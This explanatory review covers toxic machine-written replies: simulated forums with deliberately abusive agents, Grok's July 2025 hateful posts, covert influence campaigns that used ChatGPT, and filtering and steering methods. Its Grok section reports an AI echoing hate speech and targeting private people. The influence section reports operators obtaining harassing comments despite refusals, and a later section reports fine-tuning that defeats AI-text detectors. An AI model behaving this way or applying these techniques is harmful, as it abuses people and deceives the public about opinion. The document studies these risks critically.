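Sanders and colleagues argued that an accurate preview has to include the public's toxicity. These studies partly support that claim, because a polite model does misrepresent angry people. An agency that asks a chat assistant to play its critics will probably get a reassuring answer. But a model that is allowed to be toxic won't necessarily be toxic at the right rate, about the right things or when imitating the right people.

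When a model produces toxic replies more often than real users do, removing some of them makes the preview more accurate. Suppose 5% of real replies are toxic but 15% of a model's are. Keeping all the civil replies and a random 30% of the toxic ones would bring the toxic share down to about 5%. This would correct the average, but a post that makes people unusually angry would still need its own estimate, and the remaining toxic replies might be caricatures of real ones.

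A developer can only make this correction after measuring the error, and a preview of 30 replies is far too small to measure it. If the true rate of toxic replies were 5%, about one such preview in five would contain none. Reliably distinguishing a 5% rate in real replies from a 10% rate in generated ones would take over 400 replies of each kind. The developer would also have to repeat the check for each new model, because the direction of the error varies between models. All three studies used models that newer ones have since surpassed, so their figures can't be applied to a tool built today.

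In every test, the researchers also knew beforehand that the user had replied, whereas an agency trying to predict the reaction to an unpublished draft doesn't know who will answer it. If the agency simulated a representative sample of its followers, it would include many people who would have read the message without replying, and it might miss outsiders who saw the message because someone angry shared it. Even if each imitation were perfect, the simulated replies would then come from the wrong group of people. A generator trained on replies to past announcements avoids part of this problem because its training data come only from people who chose to respond.

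## Simulated forums with abusive members

Platform owners and researchers often want to know how a new rule would change a whole discussion, which they can't learn by previewing replies to one message. To find out, researchers build an artificial forum and fill it with agents, which are simulated users, each made up of a profile and a language model that writes as the person described. The agents post and answer each other, and the researchers can run the same forum with and without the rule. Platforms rarely let outsiders run such experiments on real users, and doing so would raise the same questions of consent that Kilcher's bots did.

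Tests of moderation need abusive agents because a moderator has nothing to do in a polite forum. *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (2025) describes simulated discussions meant to challenge an AI facilitator. Some participants were trolls, and the researchers also had to tell the ordinary participants to respond to toxic speech. Participants given that instruction produced toxic speech even when there were no trolls.

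Some tests of platform design also need abuse. In a 2023 simulation by Petter Törnberg and others, a feed of posts that were popular with a user's political opponents led to less toxic conversation than two more conventional feeds. The simulation couldn't have shown this difference if its agents were never rude. Other design questions don't require abuse. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), for example, measured whether changes to a feed made agents engage more with news.

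### One simulation, step by step

*Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti, 2026) presents COSMOS, a simulator with 30 agents. Each agent's profile combines demographic details from a US survey with personality scores from Reddit users. Agent 19, for example, is a 30-year-old Republican man with a high income, very low agreeableness and very high neuroticism.

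In each of 50 rounds, the program goes through the agents in random order and has each one either start a thread or write a comment, with equal probability. For a new thread, it draws one of 20 topics, half of them neutral (such as food) and half contentious (such as abortion). For a comment, it picks an existing text, usually a recent one. The model receives the agent's profile, along with either the topic or the chosen text and the post that opened its thread, and writes up to 100 words. Perspective scores the result, and anything above 0.6 counts as toxic.

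COSMOS also runs a second copy of the forum with moderation. When an agent writes something toxic there, it can receive a warning, which the program stores as the agent's memory and includes in later prompts. Both copies use the same random seed, so identical prompts produce identical texts, and the copies differ only because of the moderation and its effects.

In the published example, Agent 19 writes a toxic post about gay marriage and gets a warning. His next reply is less toxic than in the unmoderated copy of the simulation, and so is the response to it from Agent 6, a 76-year-old woman whom no moderator has contacted.

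### Permission to be toxic

Fidone and colleagues used an "uncensored" version of SOLAR, a model with about 10 billion parameters. They tried three prompts and compared the output's toxicity with that of real Reddit comments. The last column shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

| What the prompt said about toxic language | Toxic share of output | Divergence from real comments |
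|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.03% | 1.37 |
| The user may use it | 27.43% | 0.57 |
| Decide from the user's personality and the context | 8.12% | 0.07 |

Removing a model's restrictions therefore didn't make it abusive. At the first rate, a run of 1,500 texts would contain fewer than one toxic text on average. Explicit permission made the agents too toxic, even though the prompt said they could use toxic language only if they wanted to. A model trained to follow instructions may treat the mention of insults as a hint to include some. Asking the model to judge from the profile and the thread gave the closest match, so the team used that prompt.

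### Toxicity that spreads from comment to comment

In the unmoderated runs, more toxic texts tended to have more toxic comments directly below them (rank correlation 0.39). Fidone and colleagues take this as proof that the agents influence each other, but a shared topic could produce the same correlation. A thread about abortion, for example, may have a hostile opening post and hostile comments even if no agent reacts to another's tone.

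They have better evidence from a run with only the five most toxic agents and the least toxic one. The agents' typical toxicity rose, including that of the mildest, although their profiles hadn't changed. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test, reported in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*. They ran 200 pairs of discussions, and the two in each pair differed only in whether the first agent to reply had instructions to be hostile or constructive. The hostile version raised the average toxicity of the later, neutral agents by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they could see the whole conversation.

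Abuse also appears without an abusive post to provoke it. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined Moltbook, a public forum where AI agents do the posting, and found that only 29.8% of toxic replies were under toxic posts. Contagion may still play a part, since toxic, manipulative and malicious texts together made up 27.6% of everything on the forum, so toxic replies were probably more common under toxic posts than elsewhere. But a moderation test that included only spreading hostility would miss agents that insult others under harmless posts.

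### Warnings and bans

COSMOS tested one standard warning, three kinds of personalised warning and four bans. The model wrote the personalised warnings from the agent's profile and the offending text, in a kind tone, a stern tone or with no tone specified. The bans differed in how many toxic texts an agent could write before being banned. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the change in average toxicity among the texts that remained.

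| Intervention | Change in total toxicity | Texts lost | Change in toxicity per remaining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard warning | −2% | 0% | −2% |
| Personalised, free choice of tone | −8% | 0% | −8% |
| Personalised, kind | −3% | 0% | −3% |
| Personalised, stern | −2% | 0% | −2% |
| Ban after the 2nd toxic text | about −52% | 45% | about −13% |
| Ban after the 3rd | about −38% | 32% | about −9% |
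| Ban after the 5th | about −22% | 16% | about −7% |
| Ban after the 9th | about −6% | 4% | about −2% |

The strictest ban reduced toxicity by far the most, halving the forum's total, but mainly because it removed nearly half the texts. Those that remained were only about 13% less toxic on average. The best warning reduced toxicity by 8% without silencing anyone, but that result is less certain. The warning made no difference in one of the five runs, and in three of the others the reduction was significant only at the lenient 10% level.

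The figures for the strictest ban also suggest that the forum was more hostile than the researchers had intended. The ban removed harmless texts amounting to 27% of all texts and toxic ones amounting to 18%. At least 18% of the texts in the unmoderated forum were therefore toxic, more than twice the rate in the prompt test. The researchers had matched the prompt to real comments before the agents began provoking each other. A developer who calibrates single replies therefore needs to measure toxicity again once the forum is running.

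It is also unclear whether people would react to the warnings as the agents did. The prompt told each warned agent to consider past moderation when deciding whether to be toxic, so some of the improvement may come from the model following instructions. A real troll might enjoy the attention. Fidone and colleagues acknowledge that someone still needs to compare the agents' responses to moderation with people's.

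Personality also had too strong an effect on the agents' toxicity. The correlation between agreeableness and toxicity was −0.18 among real Reddit users but −0.32 among the agents. This resembles the generative exaggeration that Nudo's team found in imitations of individual users.

### A close average with the abuse in the wrong place

A simulated forum can have roughly the right amount of toxicity and still be misleading about moderation, as a replica of part of Voat shows. Voat was a lightly moderated site similar to Reddit that ran from 2014 to 2020 and took in communities that Reddit had banned. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) recreated its technology section, v/technology, in *Operational Validation of Large-Language-Model Agent Social Simulation*. The first version of the paper reported one simulated month. A 2026 revision, the source of the figures here, compares 30 simulated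 months with 30 real ones.

The team chose Dolphin, an open model whose developers had removed most of its restrictions. They argued that the usual training makes models agreeable, so a simulation of a contentious forum would look too friendly. They avoided commercial services for both writing and scoring because those services restrict toxic content and because other researchers can't reproduce results that depend on a company's servers. For scoring, they used an open classifier trained on the ToxiGen dataset.

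Each agent had a political leaning, some interests and a set level of toxicity. The first version had four toxicity levels, from "Absolutely No" to "Extremely". The agents commented on each other's posts and shared links that real Voat users had posted. They had no long-term memory, and the model received only the last few items in a thread.

Mean toxicity was 0.143 in the simulation and 0.119 on Voat. The difference is too large to be chance, but the simulation might seem close enough until one separates opening posts from comments:

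| Mean toxicity score | Real Voat | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| All texts | 0.119 | 0.143 |
| Opening posts | 0.031 | 0.116 |
| Comments | 0.189 | 0.161 |

The simulated opening posts were almost four times as toxic as the real ones, while the simulated comments were 15% less toxic than real ones. These errors partly cancel in the average. Multiplying every simulated score by 0.83 would correct the overall mean to 0.119, but opening posts would still be three times as toxic as real ones, and comments would fall to 29% below the real level.

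Removing all the toxicity in opening posts would eliminate about 32% of all toxicity in the simulation but only 11% on the real Voat, given the number of posts and comments in each forum and ignoring any effect on the comments below. A platform that used the simulation to choose a moderation rule might therefore hire people to check new threads when most of the abuse was in the replies.

Tomašević and colleagues suggest that the toxicity settings, the prompts for opening posts and the choice of links encouraged confrontational openings. The agents had no memory, so they couldn't carry a quarrel over from an earlier thread, which may help explain the mild comments. Repeat encounters were also rarer, with 5.9% of interacting pairs meeting more than once, compared with 8.7% on Voat. Arguments did not escalate as threads got longer. Texts deeper in a thread were somewhat more toxic, but only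 because comments were more toxic than opening posts.

The researchers say that the toxicity came from the profiles and the uncensored model, and don't claim that the forum's design made the agents hostile. When they replaced the profiles with neutral ones in a shorter test, mean toxicity fell by 47%, while varying the temperature from 0.3 to 0.9 made little difference. The drop might not be as large in the main simulation, because the shorter test started from a mean toxicity of 0.459, more than three times the main simulation's.

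### Hostility between political groups

A simulation also has to get the targets of abuse right, especially if it tests a feed that brings political opponents together. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2026) checked this against Twitter conversations from Italy's 2022 general election. They gave 100 agents political affiliations, activity levels and toxicity levels drawn from real users, and had them discuss immigration, civil rights, nuclear energy and a welfare benefit for 21 simulated days. They used two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama models, and varied the feed and whether the agents started with no connections or all connected. They ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

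For each run, they measured the toxicity of the most hostile replies within each of four political groups and from each group to each of the others. They then correlated these values with the real ones. About 98% of the correlations within groups and 97% of those between groups were not statistically significant.

The result within groups is weaker evidence than it seems. With only four values, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant, so even a fairly good simulation would usually fail. The real groups also had similar levels of internal toxicity, which left little variation to reproduce. The comparison between groups is more informative because it has twelve values, so a correlation of about 0.58 would have been enough. Only 3% passed, when about 5% would pass by chance. Far more should have passed if the simulations had captured even moderately well who was hostile to whom.

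The prompt may explain part of the failure. It set a single level of conflict for each agent, based on the real user's average toxicity, regardless of whom the agent was answering. Someone who is civil to allies and vicious to one rival party can have the same average as someone who is moderately rude to everybody. The model had to guess from the profile and the conversation which kind of user it was imitating. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026), which examined Chirper.ai, a social network for AI agents, also found that toxic and non-toxic agents interacted with each other more than toxic and non-toxic people do.

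The Italian agents' tone varied less than that of real users, and their opinions drifted towards neutral positions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes a similar drift towards consensus in simulations that use models with ordinary safety training. The Italian models were uncensored, so removing refusals doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this drift. Composta and colleagues conclude that such simulations are far from ready to make quantitative predictions, though they think longer runs and more realistic networks would help.

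### What a closed environment prevents

The Voat, COSMOS and Italian agents posted only to artificial forums, where only the researchers would read their posts. This is a strong safeguard against the harm that Oakden-Rayner saw in Kilcher's experiment, because no member of the public can mistake an agent for a person or be insulted by one without having agreed to it. The safeguard also doesn't depend on a filter recognising abuse, so the researchers can let the agents be as hostile as the experiment requires.

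The safeguard doesn't apply when people take part. In *Attention* (2026), a study of why young adults don't speak up against cyberbullying, human participants used a simulated social network where an AI agent played the bully. Researchers have to protect participants in such a study in other ways, such as asking for their consent and limiting what the bully can write. The simulation ended each scenario with a short reflection on how serious the bullying was.

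Keeping a forum closed also doesn't control what others do with the published materials. All three teams put their code online. Fidone and colleagues also published their prompts and a comparison of which wording produces the most toxic text. Composta and colleagues acknowledge that research like theirs could help people use agents maliciously, but argue that it is needed to assess the risks. A conference checklist included a question about what they had done to prevent or reduce harm, with access control and reproducibility among its examples. They answered that they had shared the model versions and the full prompts, which makes the study easier to check but does nothing to prevent misuse.

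Publication probably adds little to what a harasser could already do. The models were already available, and anyone can write a sentence permitting insults. The software that makes agents behave like users may help a harasser more. The Voat program, for instance, decides when each agent becomes active and has it answer mentions before doing anything else, which would also make a fake account more convincing. But the program communicates with its own server, so anyone using it on a real platform would still need accounts there and a way past the platform's defences against bots.

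Tomašević and colleagues also published their simulation results, with a warning that the files contain offensive text. Such text could end up in the training data of later models. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) fine-tuned models on posts from Moltbook, which made them less truthful and worse on measures of alignment. The Voat simulations produced only about 45,000 texts, too few to matter much in a collection taken from the whole web, but the experiment by Feldman's team showed that this is more than enough to change a small model's tone. Tomašević's team could have published the code and toxicity scores openly and, as with ToxiGen, asked people who wanted the texts to state their purpose first.

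## Grok's replies on X and fake comments in covert campaigns

Only researchers read the agents' abuse in the closed simulations, but elsewhere machine-written replies have reached people who never asked for them. Such replies can do direct harm by insulting or frightening the person they are aimed at. Many replies from one source can also do indirect harm by giving a false picture of public opinion, and polite replies can do this as well as rude ones.

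### Sixteen hours in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. Anyone on X can tag "@grok" in a thread, and it replies publicly under its own name. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, an update to the surrounding software added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. The next day, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that in some cases nobody had prompted it to mention the Nazis. Grok also suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to the AFP report *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (ARY News, 2025).

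Some of the replies were about private individuals. The Daily Dot (2025) reproduced a post by Will Stancil, one of the targets, who complained that Grok was publishing "violent rape fantasies about members of the public" and offered to help any lawyer who wanted to sue X.

xAI switched off Grok's replies on X after about 16 hours, and X deleted some of the posts. The company then tested the instructions to find the ones responsible, and blamed three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to "reflect that in your response". The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". xAI said that these lines led Grok to put an engaging answer ahead of its values, and to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

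None of the three lines is an instruction to write hateful replies. The second and third would even be reasonable for a preview tool like the one Sanders and colleagues built, because a health agency's staff could read the replies in private and learn from them. Grok instead posted its replies under the name of a company's product, for the people they were about to see.

xAI's explanation may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the July 4 weekend xAI had changed Grok's public instructions to say that it should not shy away from politically incorrect claims. The timing favours xAI's account, because the worst replies came right after the July 7 update and not after the weekend change. But the two sets of instructions could have reinforced each other, and xAI released no results from its tests.

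The company deleted the added instructions, reran the threads that had triggered the toxic replies, and promised more monitoring and checks before each release. It also published the new system prompt, the standing instructions that Grok receives. According to The Decoder, these instructed Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume that posts on X were biased. That should make Grok less likely to echo a hostile thread.

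xAI had already been testing its models before connecting them to X. Those tests didn't prevent the incident because the update left the model alone and changed the instructions sent to it. As Fidone and colleagues also found, new wording in the prompt can make the same model far more toxic, so a developer who edits a tested model's prompt has to test it again.

### A toxic rate of 0.09%

A faulty update caused the July replies, so they don't show how Grok usually behaved. The best source on its usual behavior is *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), which covers 182,707 threads involving Grok from March to early October 2025, with 1,098,394 tweets by Grok and human users. The researchers ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. It flagged 366 replies, or 0.09% of the total, and three people then read all of them. That percentage implies that the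 sample contained about 400,000 replies by Grok.

The reviewers found that toxic replies commonly arose in two ways. In the first, a user asked Grok to play a character. At one user's request, Grok translated a message of condolence about floods in Nepal in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with added swear words. In the second, Grok copied the tone of the person it was answering. After a user swore at it and used a slur, Grok gave an explanation full of swearing about why a dead animal's feet move in boiling water. Neither way requires technical skill. Migliarini and colleagues did not report how many replies came from each.

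xAI blamed the July replies on Grok copying users' tone, but Grok was already abusive before then. One of the printed replies, whose text gives the date as March 17, opens by insulting a user and then gives an informative answer about a web page the Pentagon had removed. Deleting the July instructions therefore can't have removed every cause of the abuse.

Many of the 366 replies probably hurt nobody. The classifier put 150 in its "obscene" category, 117 under general toxicity, 63 under insults and 36 under sexually explicit text. The Nepal translation is obscene but isn't rude to anyone, and the boiling-water reply is fairly friendly, so neither clearly counts as toxic. But one of the sexually explicit examples is a pornographic description involving another user.

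The count also misses a good deal. The sampling period includes July 8, yet the classifier recorded no threats and no identity attacks, its category for hatred of a group. There are several likely reasons:

- X had deleted some of the worst replies before the team could collect them. Migliarini and colleagues call their rate a lower bound for this reason.
- In July the team sampled only about 150 conversations in each six-hour period, so the 16 hours of the incident would have contributed around 400.
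- The program considered a reply only if its general toxicity score was above 0.9. A calmly worded claim about Jewish surnames could easily score less.
- The program gave each reply a single category and checked for obscenity and insults before identity attacks. An obscene attack on an ethnic group would have gone down as obscene.

Even so, 0.09% is a low rate. About 5% of the real political replies that Nudo and colleagues studied were toxic. They used a different classifier and a lower threshold, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than fifty to one. Outside the July incident, Grok was probably much less toxic than the people arguing around it.

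A low toxicity rate can still produce a lot of abuse, because one program can post as many replies as an enormous number of users. A bot that writes a million replies a day at a toxicity rate of 0.09% produces 900 toxic ones, or about 330,000 a year. Each is public, so people other than the recipient can read it. The average Grok reply in the sample got 39 likes.

An average over seven months also hides short bursts of abuse. Suppose a bot writes the same number of replies every day for 220 days, and on one of those days, one in ten replies is abusive. That day adds only 10% / 220 ≈ 0.045 percentage points to the average. Daily or hourly rates are therefore more useful for deciding when to switch a bot off.

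There is good evidence that Grok posted abusive replies to and about real people, but much less evidence of how the abuse affected them. Stancil's complaint is a first-hand account from one target, and GrokSet records likes and replies but not whether anyone felt threatened or left the platform.

### Staging a backlash

Grok's replies appeared under its own name, but people who run covert influence operations hide who they are, and they can use a language model to write their comments. OpenAI publishes reports on operations whose accounts it has banned from ChatGPT. These reports are useful because the company can match a comment on a public site to the prompt that produced it.

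OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) describes a network, apparently from China, that used ChatGPT to fake public criticism of *Reversed Front*, a Taiwanese game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party. The operators generated dozens of critical comments in Chinese, then a long article claiming that the game had met with a widespread backlash. The comments served as evidence for the article, since a reader who checked would have found what looked like complaints from angry players.

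The same network posted a video falsely accusing Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist, of appearing in a pornographic film, and generated hundreds of short comments in English and Urdu to make the video look widely discussed. It also wrote comments for and against the closure of the US Agency for International Development. Typically, one of the network's accounts posted a comment and several others replied, so the whole conversation was fake.

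The network's two TikTok videos received 25,000 likes in total, and tweets from its main account typically got about 10,000 views. The network had written many of the comments itself, and OpenAI warned that the likes and views might also be fake. One Reddit post got 44 upvotes, and Reddit blocked or removed two others. The two Facebook pages had no followers.

### Who saw the comments

OpenAI's 2026 reports describe several more campaigns of this kind. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) includes one called Trolling Stone, which defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. After *Rolling Stone*'s Argentine edition published an unflattering article about him, the operators generated comments accusing the magazine of bad journalism and posted them under its Facebook and Instagram posts about music. Their instructions called for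 20 posts a day from each fake account.

In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described Chinese operators who posed as Americans and complained that data centers were raising household electricity bills. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described operators who promoted a supposed research institute, partly by replying to real users on the newsletter site Substack and asking them to follow the institute.

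OpenAI rates these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A rating of 1 means the activity stays on one platform and reaches no wider audience.

| Operation | Report | Engagement with its social media posts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneer Review | June 2025 | 25,000 likes on two videos, about 10,000 views per main-account tweet, some probably fake | Low 3, if the engagement was real |
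| Trolling Stone | February 2026 | Usually fewer than ten reactions on Facebook | Low 4, for articles on news sites |
| Fish Food (pro-Russian) | February 2026 | From 57 to over 150,000 views per tweet in one batch | High 3 |
| Data centers and tariffs | June 2026 | Little or none | 1 |
| Sham research institute | August 2026 | Low views, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers for most Telegram channels | Low 3 |

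In the Fish Food batch, which comes close to a natural experiment, an operator generated seven tweets with one prompt, and six X accounts each posted one. The tweet with over 150,000 views came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the one with 57 views came from an account with 827. Because the same model wrote both at the same moment, views probably depended mostly on the account, and a better reply generator would not have helped the smaller account much.

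The newest report, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026), covers a Russian operation and an Iranian one whose methods included mass commenting. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that planting false stories in established media had apparently reached more people than using fake accounts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles under false names. The Russian operation, which ran a sham think tank, was the first that OpenAI had rated 5. But its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, so the rating is weak evidence about generated comments.

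The reports therefore document the attempts to do indirect harm in detail, down to the individual prompts, but they don't show how much harm resulted. None of them measured beliefs, and views and likes don't show whether anyone came to believe that Taiwanese players hated a game or that a magazine's readers were furious with it. The low engagement suggests that most of the campaigns changed few minds. However, OpenAI can detect only operations that use its own models, and the ones it catches may be clumsier than the rest.

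Most of the comments also weren't toxic. A complaint about an electricity bill would pass a toxicity filter, and it might be sensible if a real customer had written it. It is deceptive because it was posted under a false identity, so removing the hostility from a reply generator would do little to prevent this use.

### Abuse aimed at dissidents

Hostile comments play a larger role in campaigns meant to silence someone. The February 2026 report also covers a ChatGPT user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked the model to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". According to these status reports, operators had used more than 50 fake accounts to post hostile comments about one pro-Taiwan account on X, and had sent its owner terrorist images. The status reports also described operators posting abusive replies to another critic, Hui Bo, provoking Hui into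 arguing back, and then filing thousands of complaints about Hui's answers.

OpenAI could confirm parts of what the user reported. By late November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account, and searches for Hui's name returned many impostor accounts. OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints had caused the restriction. The user also reported that some dissidents had posted less or given up because of the harassment, but officials writing to their superiors have a reason to exaggerate, and several of the targets were still active.

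One unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms by the user's own count, and fewer than 150 of them had received more than 300 shares or comments. That success rate, below 0.3%, is dismal for propaganda. But an insult that gets no likes still reaches the person it was written for, so low engagement is almost no evidence about the direct harm from harassment, although it is reassuring about indirect harm.

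It is unclear how much of this abuse came from a language model. The posts OpenAI found did not appear to come from its models. The user claimed that teams had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese open models that the teams could run on their own computers, where no company could ban them.

ChatGPT's refusals gave only partial protection. In the June 2026 case, when the operators behind the data-center comments asked for insults against the dissident Li Ying, the model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks. But the second group in the same report, which mainly criticised US tariffs, obtained comments that harassed dissidents and repeated antisemitic claims about Jewish control of public opinion.

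### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A reply can also wrong its reader without being hostile or serving a government. From late 2024 to early 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted more than 1,700 machine-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. They wanted to measure how persuasive the comments were. They didn't tell the users or the moderators, although the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. Some comments were written as if by people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor.

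The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful. This might have caught an insult, but users mainly objected that they had been experimented on without their consent, and that some had discussed painful subjects with an invented person. Oakden-Rayner had raised the same objection to the GPT-4chan bots, whose posts were vile, and the Zurich comments show that it also applies to posts that aren't. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the team decided not to publish its results.

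### Whether anyone can tell

A fake crowd can fool more people when its generated comments are hard to recognise. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025), Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo had GPT-4 write comments for old Reddit threads about the 2016 US election, and found them hard to tell from real ones by eye. But even when GPT-4's prompt included a made-up history of opposing a forum's candidate, fewer than 30% of its comments opposed that candidate, and no more than about 1% were violent.

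That model was used as its developer supplied it. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested what happens when someone fine-tunes a model first. They took 11,000 human tweets on 11 divisive subjects, such as abortion and Brexit, and had GPT-4o describe the topic and viewpoint of each. Four models then wrote new tweets from the descriptions, before and after fine-tuning on at most 2,000 ordinary tweets. Fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26 per model.

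These are the results for GPT-4o, on sets of tweets that were half human and half generated, so that guessing would be right about 50% of the time:

| Who or what judged the tweets | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on that model's own tweets | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

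Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o also used offensive words less than people did. Fine-tuning made that difference negligible, although nobody had selected the training tweets for hostility.

The classifier's 71.6% accuracy is less useful when generated comments are rare. Suppose that 5% of the comments under a post are generated, and that the classifier is right 71.6% of the time about human and generated comments alike. Among 1,000 comments, it would correctly flag about 36 of the 50 generated ones, but it would also flag about 270 of the 950 human ones, so nearly nine in ten flagged comments would be human. A defender would also rarely have that classifier, because training it requires tweets from the attacker's private model. Pagan and colleagues' classifiers were also trained on output from the models they had to detect. When Dawkins and colleagues trained detectors on the output of closely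 related models instead, accuracy generally fell further.

Judging a whole account is easier than judging a single tweet. If the classifier's errors were independent, a majority vote over 21 posts would be right about 98% of the time, and the accounts in Trolling Stone were supposed to post 20 times a day. But voting doesn't help a detector that is no better than chance, as GPTZero was here. Investigators therefore rely heavily on other evidence. They identified the fake Americans and Argentines from matching creation dates, page administrators in the wrong country, accounts that kept amplifying each other, and the prompts that OpenAI could read.

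### Fake comments as training data

Because fake comments are hard to detect, they can also end up in the data for preview tools, whose developers collect replies from the same platforms. Sanders and colleagues trained on messages that had so few responses on average that a campaign adding a few dozen comments to one message would usually outnumber the real commenters. The model would then learn the campaign's opinions, and its output could closely match the collected replies while misrepresenting what people think.

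Low engagement would not protect the tool from this. A person scrolling through X would probably never see the tweet with 57 views, but a program that collects every reply gives it the same weight as the one with 150,000. A developer could reduce the problem by dropping accounts that were created together or post the same text, but this could also remove real supporters and critics, who organise campaigns and copy each other's slogans too.

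## Filtering, steering and forecasting without hostile text

Developers who clean the training data for a reply generator usually try to remove abuse as well as fake accounts. They can instead leave the abuse in and reduce the model's toxicity as it generates text. A tool can also forecast how hostile the response to a message will be without showing anyone a reply.

### DialoGPT and the withheld script

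In 2019, Microsoft released DialoGPT, an early reply generator whose developers tried to filter out abuse. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained versions of GPT-2 on 147 million Reddit exchanges from 2005 to 2017. The largest version has 762 million parameters, the same size as the model that Sanders and colleagues later fine-tuned on health tweets.

The team dropped every exchange whose reply contained a phrase from a large blocklist of offensive language, and left out many Reddit forums because they were likely to contain offensive content. They also removed bland replies, meaning those made up almost entirely of very common three-word phrases. That makes sense for a chatbot that is supposed to be interesting, but it would be a mistake in a preview tool, because an agency needs to know how many people will say something bland like "Thank you so much for this."

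Microsoft acknowledged in the release notes that, even with the filters, the model could still write "moderately toxic/inappropriate responses". One likely reason is that a blocklist checks the words of a reply but not what the reply is answering. It would allow "Exactly, well said" even as a reply to a racist post. The DialoGPT team warned that their model might agree with unethical or offensive statements. They published no toxicity rate for the model with or without the filters, so it's unclear how much the filters helped.

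Microsoft withheld the decoding script, the short program that samples replies from the model, because of "occasional toxic outputs," according to a footnote in the paper. In its release notes, Microsoft offered the script and a live demo by invitation only.

But Microsoft released the trained models, and the sampling code it withheld was the easiest part to replace. Anyone who could write a sampling loop could use the models, and from January 2020 the release notes linked to scripts that other people had written. The project page, Microsoft's *DialoGPT* (2019), directed readers to one from Hugging Face that was ten lines long.

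### What else the filters remove

Filters can also remove harmless text, particularly text in a minority dialect. The best recent evidence comes from *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), which used a classifier to find examples of African American Language in 12 training datasets for language models. African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans use.

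One of these, C4, is a large set of web pages that exists in two versions, with and without a blocklist applied. The team's counts show how unevenly the blocklist works:

| | Before the blocklist | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Documents classified as African American Language | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |

The team also tested 16 newer filters, which use models to judge a text's language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen of them were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans.

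Both results depend on the classifier, which is often wrong. Three native speakers checked a sample of the C4 texts and found features of African American Language in fewer than a third, even among texts where the classifier was at least 80% confident. Many of the texts in the wider sample that lacked such features were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a filter ought to reject. The true gap between the dialects may therefore be smaller than the measured one. It is unlikely to be zero, though, because the blocklist also reduced the frequency of every grammatical feature the team measured, including the missing verb in "he running", and lists of names would contain few of these features.

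The blocklist also missed many inappropriate texts, often because someone had respelled a swear word or replaced letters with asterisks. The native speakers judged 28.9% of the dialect texts it left in C4 inappropriate for a model to generate, but this percentage is rough because they rarely agreed on which texts were inappropriate.

The results on social media matter most for a reply generator because it learns from text like tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters were less likely to keep tweets or song lyrics than transcripts of spoken African American Language. If a health agency's tool used such a filter, its previews could leave out some Black Americans' concerns without the agency noticing.

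Filtering the output instead of the training data doesn't avoid this problem, because toxicity classifiers have a similar bias. *How AI Fails* (2025) presents an interactive tool that gives a classifier sentences with the same meaning in two dialects, so users can see the classifier penalise people for how they say something. Filtering the output at least leaves the removed replies available to check.

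### Turning toxicity down while the model writes

A model also learns less about toxicity if its developer removes toxic text from the training data. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which such filtering made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering most kinds of questions. Li, Chen and colleagues instead added toxic text and then used activation steering to suppress the model's toxicity.

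As a language model processes a text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations, which the model uses to predict the next token. Researchers can collect the activations for many toxic and non-toxic texts and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate them. The probe's weights define a direction, and moving the activations along it raises the probe's toxicity score.

To steer the model, a program shifts the activations the other way before each new token. In simplified form,

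x′ = x − αv,

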